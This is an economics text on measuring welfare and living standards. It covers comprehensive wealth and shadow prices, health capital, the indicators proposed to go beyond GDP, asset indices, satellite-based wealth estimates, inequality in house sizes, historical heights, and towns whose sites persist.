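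Asheim (2006), in *Can NNP be used for welfare comparisons?*, is more favorable to income as a measure of welfare. He shows that growth in net national product (NNP) can indicate whether welfare is improving, even in an economy that is far from its best path. This requires revaluing investment as its price changes and correcting for inflation with an index of consumer prices only. The result fails if the index also covers the prices of investment goods. Asheim also warns against using NNP at fixed prices to judge a sudden change in a country's stocks, such as the loss of a forest. His accounts include the depletion of nature at its proper value, so using income instead of wealth would still require pricing natural resources such as fish.

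### How stocks determine welfare

The right price for a unit of capital is its shadow price, the gain in social welfare from having one more unit. Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, show how these prices connect a country's stocks to its welfare. They begin by defining welfare at time *t* as

*V*(*t*) = the sum, over all times *s* from *t* onwards, of *U*(*C*(*s*)) × e^(−δ(*s* − *t*)).

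*C*(*s*) is everything people consume at time *s*, including leisure and the services of nature, and *U* is the well-being they get from it. δ sets how much less the well-being of later people counts. If δ is zero, their well-being counts in full. If δ is 2% a year, well-being fifty years from now counts about 37% as much as well-being today.

Future consumption depends on the capital people start with and on how they and their governments will use it. Given a forecast of that behaviour, today's stocks *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on determine the path of consumption, and therefore *V*. Dasgupta allows the forecast to include governments that neglect or prey on their people, and fisheries that anyone may overfish. He needs only a theory of what would happen if the country started with its current stocks, or with slightly different ones.

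The shadow price of asset *i* is the rate at which *V* rises with the amount of that asset:

*p*ᵢ = ∂*V*/∂*K*ᵢ.

For a small change in the stocks, the change in welfare is then

Δ*V* = *p*₁Δ*K*₁ + *p*₂Δ*K*₂ + … , with one term for every asset.

The right-hand side is also the change in comprehensive wealth if we hold the shadow prices constant. So a small change raises welfare exactly when it raises wealth at constant shadow prices. (Arrow and colleagues add a term for things that change by themselves as time passes, such as technology.)

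Suppose a country gains 10 machines with a shadow price of 3 each and loses 4 units of forest with a shadow price of 5 each. Its wealth changes by 10 × 3 − 4 × 5 = +10, so welfare has gone up. If the shadow price of forest is 9 instead, the change is 30 − 36 = −6, and welfare has gone down. The change is negative whenever the shadow price of forest is above 7.5, so an economist who knows only that it lies between 5 and 9 can't say whether the country is better off.

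Holding prices constant matters because scarcity raises them. If a country's forest shrinks from 100 units to 80 while the price per unit rises from 5 to 8, the forest's value at current prices rises from 500 to 640. The relevant change is the fall from 500 to 400 at the original price.

Shadow prices can differ greatly from market prices. One more trawler in an overfished sea may sell for a good sum and still have a negative shadow price, because it helps destroy the fish that everyone else depends on. The theorem is nearly true by definition, since each shadow price is defined as the asset's contribution to welfare and the theorem adds up those contributions. It is useful because it separates counting stocks from pricing them, but it doesn't help with the pricing.

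### Five countries

Arrow and colleagues applied the theory to the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela for the period from 1995 to 2000. They valued buildings and machines at market prices, and oil, gas and metals at the world price minus the cost of extraction. A barrel of oil sold for about \$20, and it cost about \$18 to extract in the United States but only \$4 in Venezuela, so a barrel in the ground was worth more than six times as much in Venezuela. They valued forests for their timber and for services such as recreation and erosion control.

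To measure education, they assumed that each extra year of schooling makes a worker about 9% more productive, and they used wages to value the result. They also assumed that oil in the ground gains 5% in value each year, which makes countries with oil richer and countries that buy it poorer. They charged each country for its share of the damage from global carbon emissions, at \$50 per ton of carbon.

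| Change in wealth, 1995–2000 (billions of US dollars at 2000 prices) | United States | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Natural capital | +8 | −113 |
| Education | +4,716 | +61 |
| Buildings and machines | +2,493 | +4 |
| Rising value of oil | −1,367 | +322 |
| Carbon damage | −172 | −12 |
| Total | +5,678 | +262 |

Total wealth grew in both countries, but so did the population. In the United States, wealth grew by 1.39% a year and the population by 1.17%, so wealth per person grew by only 0.22%. In Venezuela, wealth per person fell by about 0.8% a year. Venezuela's gain in education came from having more adults, since the average adult had slightly less schooling at the end of the period than at the start.

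Arrow and colleagues then added the growth of total factor productivity, the growth in output that additional labour and capital can't explain. They treated it as a rough measure of improvements in knowledge and institutions. This raised the American figure to 1.70% a year and lowered the Venezuelan one to about −2.9%. They concluded that all five countries except Venezuela were maintaining their wealth per person.

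Most of the American growth therefore comes from a residual, which can be wrong. If a country produces more by using up nature faster, and the productivity calculation omits nature, the extra output looks like an advance in knowledge. Brazil's result is also uncertain because it depends on the price assigned to carbon. Its wealth per person grew by 0.14% a year at \$50 a ton, but would have fallen by 0.49% a year at \$500.

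### The price of a longer life

None of these figures includes health. Arrow and colleagues treat health as a stock too, consisting of the years of life people can expect to have left. To price it, they start from the value of a statistical life, which economists commonly estimate from the wages of dangerous jobs.

Suppose two jobs are alike except that the riskier one pays \$630 more a year and kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year. Among 10,000 workers in the riskier job, one more dies each year on average, and together they earn an extra \$6.3 million, which is the value of a statistical life (\$630 ÷ 0.0001). Each worker has accepted a small risk for a small payment, much as a house buyer accepts a little more noise for a lower price, but none has agreed to die for \$6.3 million.

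Arrow and colleagues adopted the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of \$6.3 million for the year 2000. For the other four countries, they scaled it down according to income, using a pattern that an earlier review had found across countries. This gave \$2.1 million for Venezuela and \$1.3 million for India.

The average American could expect about 16 more years of life, after discounting later years at 5%, so each of those years was worth about \$392,000. Falling death rates added 0.145 of a year per person, worth about \$57,000. Over the same period, the stock of buildings and machines grew by only about \$6,000 per person. (Arrow and colleagues had no death rates for 1995, so they assumed that the improvement from 1995 to 2000 was the same as the one from 2000 to 2005.)

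They conclude that health capital is worth more than twice as much as all other forms of capital combined. Their figures per person imply much higher ratios of about 21 to 1 in the United States, 11 to 1 in Venezuela, and more than 120 to 1 in China and India. In the United States, health capital would still be worth more than twice as much as all other capital if they had valued a statistical life at only \$0.7 million, a ninth of the figure they used.

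The largest weight by far in a stock-based measure of welfare therefore comes from choices, and the measure shares their weaknesses as evidence. If miners underestimate the danger of their work, or have no safer job to go to, their extra pay will be too low, and economists who rely on it will undervalue everybody's health. The link to choice is even less direct for Venezuelans, because their figure comes from an American estimate and a formula for income.

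Health also outweighs the other kinds of capital in the accounts. China's stock of buildings and machines grew by 75% in five years, and its wealth per person, excluding health, grew by 2.92% a year before any adjustment for productivity. Including health lowers that growth rate to 0.13%, almost the same as the rate for health alone.

Including health changes the growth of Venezuela's wealth per person from about −0.8% a year to 0.05%. Arrow and colleagues then subtract the 2.12% annual decline in productivity, which gives −2.07%. This subtraction seems too large, because it treats the decline in productivity as if it also destroyed 2.12% of people's remaining years of life. If we apply the decline only to capital other than health, it reduces wealth by about \$4,200 per person a year, while everything else adds about \$1,100. Venezuela still fails the test, but its wealth per person falls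 by only about 0.13% a year.

### Objections and replies

In *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013) replied to comments from other economists that the journal had printed alongside the study. Robert Solow and Kirk Hamilton were alarmed by the size of health capital. Hamilton suspected double counting, because people want to live partly so that they can consume things, and the accounts already include the capital that produces those things.

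Arrow and colleagues answered with a model in which health does nothing except keep a person alive. Survival still has a high value, because nobody can enjoy consumption without it. In money, that value is

*U*(*C*) ÷ *U*′(*C*),

the well-being from everything a person consumes, divided by the well-being from one more dollar. Someone who already consumes \$50,000 a year gets little from one more dollar, so the ratio can be very large. This seems to answer Hamilton, because the model prices one more chance of survival while holding the person's wealth fixed.

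Their numerical illustration is less convincing. Using a common formula for *U* and a value of \$6.3 million for a whole remaining life, they find that life stops being worth living below about \$400 of consumption a year, close to the World Bank's poverty line. But this compares the value of a whole remaining life with a single year's consumption. With their value for one year of life, \$392,000, the same formula gives about \$5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and would presumably say their lives are worth living. The formula may describe well-being badly at low incomes.

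Sjak Smulders objected to the forecasting. A shadow price depends on the entire future of the economy, so an economist needs a model of that future to calculate it. He argued that with such a model, she could calculate the change in welfare directly, without shadow prices. Arrow and colleagues replied that models are only as good as their assumptions and that market prices contain information that no model has, so they would use both models and market prices. That is reasonable for machines, because people consider the future when they buy and sell them, but it helps little with a wetland that has no market price because nobody trades it.

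Even for oil, which people trade every day, the forecast can determine the result. The assumption that oil in the ground gains 5% in value each year comes from a theory of how owners with good foresight would extract it. Hamilton pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with a study of imperfect economies. Arrow and colleagues conceded that the price of crude oil had not risen at the rate of interest. They still thought the rule at least as reasonable as any other, because the value of oil's scarcity is hard to separate from changes in technology and market power. Without the assumed gain, Venezuela's total wealth would have fallen by about \$60 billion instead of rising by \$262 billion.

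Solow asked whether it would be more reliable to track consumption per person, which is easier to measure. The reply was that consumption can grow for years while a country runs down the capital that supports it, so past growth is no evidence that it can continue. This is the best argument for measuring stocks, and it holds even if the measurements are poor.

Another dispute was over how to charge countries for carbon damage. Hamilton would charge each country for the damage its own emissions do to the whole world, as international law arguably requires. Arrow and colleagues charge each country for the damage it suffers from everyone's emissions, because no country in the study actually pays for the harm it does abroad. Their method suits judging whether a country's own people are getting poorer. It also lets a country emit a great deal and lose little, as China does in their accounts, because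 the climate model they used assigned it less than 1% of the world's damage.

A more basic worry is that adding up wealth allows machines to make up for lost forests without limit. In theory they can't, because the shadow price of forest should soar as the last trees become irreplaceable. But the price can change very suddenly. Dasgupta describes natural stocks that recover when they are above a threshold and collapse when they are below it. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose that a fish stock of size *N* grows each year by

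0.2*N*(1 − *N*/100) − 1.8.

At *N* = 50 the stock grows by 3.2 a year, which a fleet could catch indefinitely. At *N* = 11 it grows by about 0.16. At *N* = 9 it shrinks by about 0.16 even if nobody fishes, and keeps shrinking until it is gone. The two fish lost between 11 and 9 are therefore worth the entire fishery, but an economist who valued them at a price from when fish were plentiful would record a trivial loss. The theorem applies to small changes, and near a threshold the loss of even a few fish may be too large for it to apply.

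Many natural stocks have no reliable figures. Arrow and colleagues wanted to include fisheries but found the data too patchy. They also left out water, and for lack of data they treated each country's land as fixed in value. They accept that shadow prices are "soft", partly because people disagree about ethics as well as ecology. They recommend publishing wealth as a range instead of a single figure, though they report their own growth rates to a hundredth of a percentage point.

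### Official accounts

In its 2006 and 2011 reports, the World Bank estimated the wealth of 120 countries for 1995, 2000 and 2005. It forecast each country's consumption and treated the discounted total as the country's wealth. It then subtracted the value of natural capital and of buildings and machines, and labelled the remainder "intangible capital". In poor countries, natural capital made up about 25% of total wealth and intangible capital a little over 55%.

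Arrow and colleagues object that this method assumes what it should be testing. If a country's consumption is growing because it is selling off its oil, the forecast extends that growth into the future and the country appears to be getting wealthier. They prefer to value each stock separately and add up the results, as the United Nations did in its 2012 inclusive wealth report. That report covered 20 countries and included fisheries for only four.

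Countries still have no common standard for such accounts. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, calls on statisticians to develop one. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for calculating gross domestic product (GDP), gives more emphasis to well-being and sustainability. Countries are meant to implement it fully by 2030, which the group expects many to find difficult.

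The group proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, some of which cover five kinds of capital. It recommends measuring produced capital by the net stock of assets such as buildings and machines, and natural capital by accounts of land, water, soil and other environmental assets. Its other capital measures are only loosely stocks. They include the share of young people who are not in work, education or training, the share of people who say that most people can be trusted, and the share who have confidence in the civil service.

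A dashboard has no shadow prices, so a gain in machines can't hide the loss of a forest. The group calls such hidden losses a "sustainability mirage" and guards against them with separate indicators of greenhouse gas emissions and biodiversity. But without prices, nobody can use the dashboard to decide whether a country that gained 10 machines and lost 4 units of forest is better off.

The group's members could not agree on a single headline number. One option they considered starts from household income, adjusts it for inequality, and reduces it where health or the environment falls short of a benchmark. To set the size of each reduction, statisticians would need to know how much people value health or clean air relative to income. The group suggests that statisticians might learn this from people's choices, stated preferences, or surveys of life satisfaction, but notes that nobody has yet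 worked out the weights for most of these dimensions.

Governments are divided too. According to the United Nations (2026), some want no headline number, some want several, and others want a single index. In November 2026, Spain and Malaysia restarted the member states' talks, which are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. Some countries have begun to use such indicators, and Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 to its own statistics.

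## Estimating living standards from possessions, buildings and bodies

Wealth accounts and dashboards need statistics that many countries lack and that nobody collected for most of history. Where no one recorded what people earned or spent, researchers estimate living standards from physical traces, such as the goods in a home, the appearance of a village from space, the floor area of a ruined house, or the height of an adult. They have to test each trace against other evidence of how people lived, which is usually flawed too.

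### Possessions

By 2001, the Demographic and Health Surveys had asked households in more than 40 countries about their possessions and housing, but rarely about their spending. In *Estimating Wealth Effects Without Expenditure Data—Or Tears*, Filmer and Pritchett (2001) combined the answers into an asset index, a single score for each household.

It is hard to decide how much each item should count. If every item counts equally, a clock counts as much as a car. Prices would make better weights, but the surveys didn't record what the goods were worth or how old they were. Filmer and Pritchett also considered the weights that best predicted school enrolment, the outcome they wanted to explain. But electric light may help a child study and also indicate that the family is well off, so those weights would mix the direct effect of the light with the effect of wealth.

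They settled on principal component analysis, which derives the weights from how often households own the same goods together. The researcher rescales the items so that they all vary equally, then chooses weights, whose squares must add up to one, that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible across households. She ranks households by this sum, called the first principal component.

Suppose a survey covers three goods. A fifth of households own a television, a fifth own a refrigerator and half own a bicycle. Owning a television has a correlation of 0.7 with owning a refrigerator, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with owning a bicycle. The first principal component gives weights of 2/3 to the television, 2/3 to the refrigerator and 1/3 to the bicycle. Dividing each weight by the item's standard deviation (0.4, 0.4 and 0.5) gives 1.67 points for a television or a refrigerator and 0.67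 for a bicycle. The average household has 1 point. After subtracting this average, a household with none of the goods scores −1, one with only a bicycle −0.33, one with only a television 0.67 and one with all three 3.

The calculation uses no prices. The bicycle counts for less because owning one is a poorer guide to what else a household has. Treating the score as wealth therefore assumes that wealth is the main reason households own certain goods together, an assumption Filmer and Pritchett admit they can't test directly. In the example, the reason could be electricity, which televisions and refrigerators both need. A rich farmer in a village without power would probably have neither.

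Filmer and Pritchett applied the method to 21 items in about 88,000 Indian households, surveyed in 1992–93. A car added 1.21 to a household's score and a clock or watch 0.54. Owning more than six acres of land added only 0.10, less than half as much as a bicycle. Their index makes rural households look poorer than their spending suggests, but they argue that the spending figures may be at fault too, because they don't properly allow for services such as piped water, which are more common in towns. The choice of items also matters. In *Estimating Wealth Effects Without Expenditure Data*, a study of rural Ethiopia, Dekker notes that most such indices use a standard list of assets. The Indian list included sewing machines and refrigerators but no livestock.

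Filmer and Pritchett compared rankings by possessions and by spending using surveys from Nepal, Indonesia and Pakistan that recorded both. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 in Nepal, 0.56 in Indonesia and 0.43 in Pakistan. Between 61% and 65% of the poorest 40% by spending were also among the poorest 40% by possessions, compared with the 40% expected from a random index. In Pakistan, about 20% of the top fifth by spending were among the poorest 40% by possessions. Later comparisons have also found the index to be an unreliable substitute for spending.

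Whether this counts against the index depends on what the index is meant to measure. Filmer and Pritchett wanted to measure a household's long-run economic position, and a year's spending is a noisy measure of that because it can jump with a wedding or fall with a bad harvest. They used school enrolment to compare the two measures. A noisy measure puts some rich families among the poor and some poor ones among the rich, which narrows the apparent gap in schooling between them. In Pakistan, the gap in enrolment between the richest and poorest fifths was 36.7 percentage points when households were ranked by possessions, but only 27.5 when they were ranked by spending. In Nepal, the gap was about 34 points by either measure.

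This is weaker support for the index than it seems. Electric light is one of the items, and if it helps children stay in school, it widens the schooling gap without making the index a better measure of wealth. Filmer and Pritchett don't offer the index as a measure of poverty or current welfare, because it measures a stock of assets, such as a radio, that a family can still own after losing its income.

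### Villages seen from above

An asset index still requires someone to visit the household. Researchers now train models to predict the index from satellite images to estimate wealth where no surveyor has been. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) uses the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them. Surveyors measure it in small clusters of households, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. For every cluster, the researchers collect several years of daytime and night-time images of a square 6.72 km across. The model learns which image patterns go with which scores.

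The earliest studies estimated living standards mainly from the brightness of lights at night. By 2016, Jean and colleagues were using machine learning to predict household wealth. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud cite that work among several studies in which the best models accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in surveyed wealth. A newer model, described in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026), accounts for 63% across Africa. Studies test their models on different places and years, so the lower figure doesn't mean the newer model is worse.

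Models are better at telling rich regions from poor ones than at finding differences within a small area. Images 6.72 km across overlap by about 85% for two neighbourhoods a kilometre apart, which probably makes the neighbourhoods harder to tell apart. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* also finds that earlier methods become less accurate when applied to years they weren't trained on. This loss of accuracy matters for measuring whether a place is getting richer.

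Even a model with good overall accuracy tends to pull its predictions towards the average. Pettersson and colleagues explain this with an image of a place that scores 80. If the model has seen one such place in training and thousands of similar-looking places that score about 70, it will make smaller errors on average by predicting something nearer to 70. Poor places therefore look richer than they are, and rich places look poorer. In their data, the relationship is roughly a straight line:

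predicted wealth = *k* × true wealth + *m* + noise,

where *k* is less than 1.

Suppose average wealth is 30, *k* is 0.7 and *m* is 9. The model will predict 16, on average, for a village whose true score is 10, and 51 for a village whose true score is 60. An aid agency that helps every village with a predicted score below 15 would miss the first village. If it helped the poorest fifth of villages on the map instead, the pull towards the average alone would do no harm, because shrinking every score in the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. The noise would still cause some villages to be ranked wrongly. *Beyond Point Predictions* gives a range that should contain the true score 90% of the time, so an agency can see which villages it needs to survey before deciding.

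The problem is worse for policy evaluations. If a programme raises a group of villages by 5 points, the map will show a rise of only 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, even if the agency chose the villages at random. Pettersson and colleagues prove that the estimated effect is always *k* times the true one when the straight-line relationship holds. Their simplest correction is to estimate *k* and *m* from surveyed villages that the model didn't train on, then subtract *m* from each prediction and divide by *k*. In the example, the prediction of 16 becomes (16 − 9) ÷ 0.7 = 10, the true score. This corrects comparisons between large groups but is less useful for a single village, because dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the noise.

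The correction assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the programme. If an agency replaces thatched roofs with metal ones, the change in the images may lead the model to overestimate the gain in wealth. If it gives people radios, the images may not change, and the estimated effect would be zero even after dividing by 0.7.

An older remedy is to correct the map with a new survey. If the map's average is 34, and the model overestimates wealth by 4 points on average in the newly surveyed villages, the corrected average is 30. But such surveys cost millions of dollars, and Pettersson and colleagues considered further ones unlikely after the United States cut the budget of USAID, the aid agency that paid for them. Surveys also supply the scores that the models learn to predict, so the models reproduce the faults of the asset index. Even a perfect map would show an agency which villages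 have televisions and flush toilets, but not how much people there have to eat.

### Ruined houses

Archaeologists have many floor plans but no household surveys and usually no written records. In 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a collection of papers that use house sizes to measure economic inequality over more than 10,000 years. The papers draw on a database of about 53,000 residential buildings in about 4,000 settlements.

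The papers use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and close to 1 when one house has nearly all the floor area. A village with three houses of 40 square metres and one of 120 has a Gini coefficient of 0.25. When houses come in two sizes, the coefficient is the larger houses' share of the floor area minus their share of the number of houses, which here is one half minus one quarter.

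Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, analysed 1,173 sites with at least five measured houses each. Lasting inequality usually appeared more than a thousand years after people began to grow crops, which is evidence against the view that farming itself made societies unequal. Small settlements that stood alone typically had a Gini coefficient for house size slightly below 0.25, both before farming began and long afterwards. Inequality grew where land became scarcer than labour and where large settlements came to dominate smaller ones, and it grew most in the dominant settlements.

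Written records offer a few checks on estimates from house sizes. *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality* (Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman, 2025) reports that inscriptions from the Greek island of Delos imply a coefficient of 0.51 for wealth, compared with 0.54 for house sizes. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, Spanish colonial documents imply 0.80 for income, compared with 0.75 for house sizes including the royal palaces. The figures are close, but they come from cities with written records, and most of the sites are very different from those cities.

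House size seems to track income, a flow, better than wealth, a stock. In *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) found that a preindustrial settlement with twice as many houses as another had houses about 11% larger on average. This is close to the increase of about 12% in income per person that models of cities predict for each doubling of population. The evidence is indirect because these incomes are predicted, not measured. Wealth is usually more unequal than income, so the researchers treat the inequality coefficients for house size as minimum estimates of inequality in wealth. In the modern United States, floor area per person barely changes with city size, partly because people can commute to well-paid jobs from large, cheap houses in the suburbs.

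Floor area does not show who owned a house. In Edinburgh in 1860, tenants occupied 87% of private homes, so the value of most homes added to a landlord's wealth. Floor area also does not show the quality of the building or, more seriously for welfare, how many people lived in it. The collection counts extra workers in a household as a form of wealth. That may be reasonable for comparing households, but a family of ten has no more room per person than a family of five in a house half the size.

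The largest errors probably come from what survives. Grand buildings last longer than huts, and archaeologists are more likely to dig them up. Suppose a town has one palace of 1,000 square metres and 99 huts of 50. Its coefficient is 0.16. If archaeologists find the palace and only nine of the huts, they will calculate 0.59. If they mistake the palace for a temple and leave it out, they will calculate 0. Kohler and colleagues include monumental buildings if the excavators thought that somebody lived there. They also recalculate each coefficient many times from random draws of the houses found, and a wide spread of results warns them that a few buildings may be driving the estimate. But no amount of redrawing can bring back huts that rotted away. (Surviving texts are selective in a similar way, since most people left none.)

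### Height

Boulding counted human bodies as part of the capital stock, and bodies also reflect past living conditions. An adult's height depends on her genes and on net nutrition, which is the food she ate as a child minus what her body needed for other purposes, such as fighting disease. Because early childhood matters most, a 40-year-old's height is evidence about conditions nearly 40 years ago. It can be the only evidence when army doctors measured recruits but nobody kept accounts.

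Researchers check height against mortality and income, with mixed results. According to *A century of trends in adult human height*, countries where successive generations grew taller also tended to have larger falls in mortality in middle and old age, with a correlation of −0.58 for men and −0.68 for women. Height differences between countries are harder to interpret. Angus Deaton's *Height, health, and development* (2007) examines 43 developing countries and finds no consistent relationship between adult height and either childhood mortality or living conditions. African women are taller than one would expect from their low incomes, poor reported nutrition and the high death rates of African children. Within Africa, adults tend to be taller where childhood mortality is higher.

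Deaton's explanation is that disease has two opposite effects on average adult height. It stunts children who survive it, which he calls scarring, and it kills the weakest, who would probably have been shorter adults. Suppose that half the girls in a healthy country grow to 150 cm and half to 170 cm, for an average of 160 cm. In another country, where girls have the same genes, disease takes 1 cm off every survivor's height and kills 40% of the shorter group and 10% of the taller group. Of every 100 girls, 30 from the shorter group and 45 from the taller group survive. They average 161 cm, which is 1 cm more than women in the healthy country, although disease has stunted all of them and killed a quarter of the girls.

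If the disease instead killed 4% and 1%, the average would be about 159.2 cm, and height would correctly indicate that the second country was less healthy. *Adult height and childhood disease* develops a model with this property and finds evidence of taller survivors in the poorest countries with the highest mortality. Judging welfare by height alone will therefore be most misleading where children are most likely to die.

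### Who was measured

American incomes grew quickly in the decades before the Civil War, yet the soldiers' records suggest that men born around 1860 were more than an inch shorter than men born in the early 1830s. In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) question whether Americans really became shorter. Most of the soldiers were volunteers, and taller men tend to earn more in civilian jobs. As the economy grew, tall men may have become less willing to enlist.

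Suppose that half of all men are 168 cm tall and half are 176 cm. If an army attracts both groups equally, its average height is 172 cm. If better jobs then draw taller men away, the army may get three short recruits for every tall one, and its average falls to 170 cm even though heights in the population haven't changed. Adjusting for occupation doesn't solve the problem, because the labourers who enlist may be those with the worst prospects.

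Bodenhorn and colleagues compared 169 height samples from 101 studies. Height fell by at least 1 cm within a decade in only 20% of the samples from armies that measured nearly all young men for conscription, but in more than half of the volunteer samples and 70% of the prisoner samples. The comparison is more direct in France, where students entering the elite École Polytechnique became shorter in the 1820s and 1830s while conscripts became slowly taller throughout the century.

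Komlos and A'Hearn (2019), in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, reply that the decline in American heights was real. They point out that nobody expected heights to fall in every industrialising country, so data on European conscripts can't settle the American case. Bodenhorn and colleagues had also averaged 21 North American samples and found a fall of only about 0.2 cm. But those samples included slaves and wealthy groups, whose diets had not worsened, and ran to about 1890, by which time heights were recovering. Food records are independent evidence of the decline. One estimate is that calories produced per person fell by 11% and protein by 18% between 1840 and 1850. Food had become much more expensive relative to manufactured goods, so people could have had higher incomes but worse diets.

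Komlos and A'Hearn also reran the test for selection on Union Army soldiers. Men who enlisted later in the war were a quarter of an inch to an inch shorter than men in the same age group who enlisted earlier. But among men who enlisted in the same year, those born later were generally shorter too. Komlos and A'Hearn conclude that selection lowered the average height without distorting the trend. But their test can't exclude every kind of selection. If the army drew its younger recruits from a shorter part of the population than its older recruits, and did so equally in every year of the war, the data would look the same as if Americans had become shorter. In their reply, *Diagnosing Sample-Selection Bias in Historical Heights* (2019), Bodenhorn and colleagues say that their own test can detect selection but not correct for it.

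Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to correct for the fact that military height records cover only men who enlisted. He linked soldiers to their childhood census records and compared them with a random sample of the population to estimate who was likely to enlist. He also needed a variable that affected enlistment but not height, and used Abraham Lincoln's share of each county's vote in 1860. If men from strongly pro-Lincoln counties were more likely to enlist for political reasons, comparing their heights with those of otherwise similar recruits from elsewhere helps show how enlistment was related to height.

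Zimran's correction for who enlisted reduces the estimated fall in average height between men born in 1832 and men born in 1860 from 1.29 inches to 0.64 inches. The main distortion came from combining Civil War soldiers with men who joined the less attractive peacetime army afterwards. Bodenhorn and colleagues cite work by Mroz showing that Zimran's method may fail if several unobserved traits affect who enlists, so the exact figure is uncertain. But since the food records also point to worse diets, it seems likely that Americans did get shorter, by perhaps half the uncorrected estimate.

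## Testing whether an outcome was chosen or inherited

A state of the world reveals people's values only to the extent that they could have changed it and did not want to. Nobody chooses their own height, and most residents of a town didn't choose its buildings, though buildings look more like a choice.

When a change is expensive, the fact that people haven't made it is weak evidence that they are content with things as they are. If moving a family's kitchen from the street side of the house to the garden side would cost \$50,000, the family may leave it where it is even if they dislike it there. If the move would cost \$500, leaving the kitchen alone would be much better evidence that they are content. Even then, the observer has to assume that the family could make the change without anyone else's agreement, and that the people who decide are the people who live with the result.

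### Houses that outlast demand

Builders can add houses quickly when people want to move to a city, but houses disappear slowly when people want to leave. Glaeser and Gyourko use this difference in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (2005) to explain why many American cities are full of houses that nobody would build today.

Suppose a house costs \$100,000 to build. At an interest rate of 5%, a builder needs \$5,000 a year in rent to make it worthwhile, and in a prosperous factory town people will pay that. Then the factories close and wages fall by \$3,000 a year. People will stay only if rents fall by \$3,000 too, and at a rent of \$2,000 the house is worth only \$40,000. Nobody will spend \$100,000 to build another, but owners will keep renting out sound houses because \$2,000 a year is better than nothing. If 1% of the houses fall down each year and nobody replaces them, 74% will still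 be standing thirty years later.

An observer who only counted houses would think the town had lost about a quarter of its appeal. If she valued the houses at their construction cost, she would overstate their value to residents by two and a half times. Today's residents would rather live there at \$2,000 a year than go elsewhere, but she would be wrong to infer the much stronger preference for a town of this size in this place.

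To detect the error, she can compare the price of a house with the cost of building it. Glaeser and Gyourko put the cost of building a modest house at about \$98,000 in 2000 prices. In at least a quarter of the 102 cities they examined in the 1980 census, the median house was worth much less than that. In Flint, Michigan, and Gary, Indiana, at least two thirds of single-family houses were worth less than their building cost in both 1980 and 1990, compared with well under 10% in Los Angeles. These figures are rough, because the census recorded owners' guesses at their homes' values but not the homes' sizes. Even so, the test predicts population growth over the following decade, which was 2.7 percentage points lower for every extra 10% of a city's houses that were worth less than their building cost.

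House prices also respond to decline much more than population does. Among cities that were losing population, each additional 1% loss was associated with an additional 1.8% fall in house prices over the decade. Among growing cities, each additional 1% of population growth was associated with a rise of only 0.23%. A declining city's house prices are therefore a better guide than its size to how much people like it.

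Cheap houses also change who lives in a shrinking city. People with degrees tend to leave when the jobs go, while people with weaker ties to the labour market lose less by staying and gain more from a low rent. Glaeser and Gyourko found that cities that shrank more lost graduates faster, but that this relationship vanished once they controlled for house prices. Such cities are poor partly because poor people moved there, or stayed, for houses they could afford, so their poverty can't all be attributed to the effect of living there.

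### Towns that stay where they are

A town can keep its site for thousands of years because newcomers want to be where other people already are. Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on earlier events whose causes may have long since gone. Railway gauge, the width between the rails, is a standard example. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, new railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured a different one. The gauge of such a railway is therefore poor evidence of what its engineers thought best.

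Ideally, an economist would test whether a town's site is path-dependent by wiping out one set of towns, leaving a similar set alone, and seeing where people rebuild. Michaels and Rauch (2014), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, used the fall of the western Roman Empire as something close to this experiment. Roman towns in Britain and France had similar institutions and sizes. After the last legions left Britain in about 410, its towns collapsed, and between 450 and 600 it had no working towns. Many French towns survived. If the Roman sites had still been the best ones, people in Britain would have gone back to them.

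French towns were more likely than British ones to stay near Roman sites. Michaels and Rauch divided Britain and France into one-kilometre squares and compared those that had a Roman town with those that did not. Between 700 and 1700, a British site was roughly 7 to 13 times as likely to have a town within five kilometres if it had once had a Roman one. In France the ratio was about three times as high. Today, only 3 of Britain's 20 largest cities are near the site of a Roman town, compared with 16 of France's, according to *BAD LOCATIONS* (2018), the Economic History Society's summary of the published version of the study. Sites in the two countries persisted about equally from the Iron Age to Roman times, so British towns had not always been more likely to move.

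The Romans built their towns along the roads their army used. In the Middle Ages the roads decayed and ships improved, so access to the sea became more valuable. Medieval towns in Britain were about two and a half times as likely as Roman ones to be on the coast or on a navigable river that led to it, while in France the proportion barely changed. The British comparison suggests that French merchants lived in towns like Troyes and Dijon, both far from navigable water, because the Romans had put towns there, rather than because the merchants didn't care much about shipping.

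The towns' sites seem to have affected their growth. In both countries, towns with coastal access in 1200 grew almost 10% faster per century over the next 600 years. The 2014 draft estimates that if every French town with at least 5,000 people in 1200 had had such access, those towns would together have had 23% to 29% more people by 1800. If only the towns within 25 kilometres of a suitable site had gained access, the figure would be 10% to 12%. But people in larger towns are not necessarily happier, and some of the extra townspeople would presumably have come from other places. The estimates also leave out the cost of rebuilding inland towns such as Troyes beside the water.

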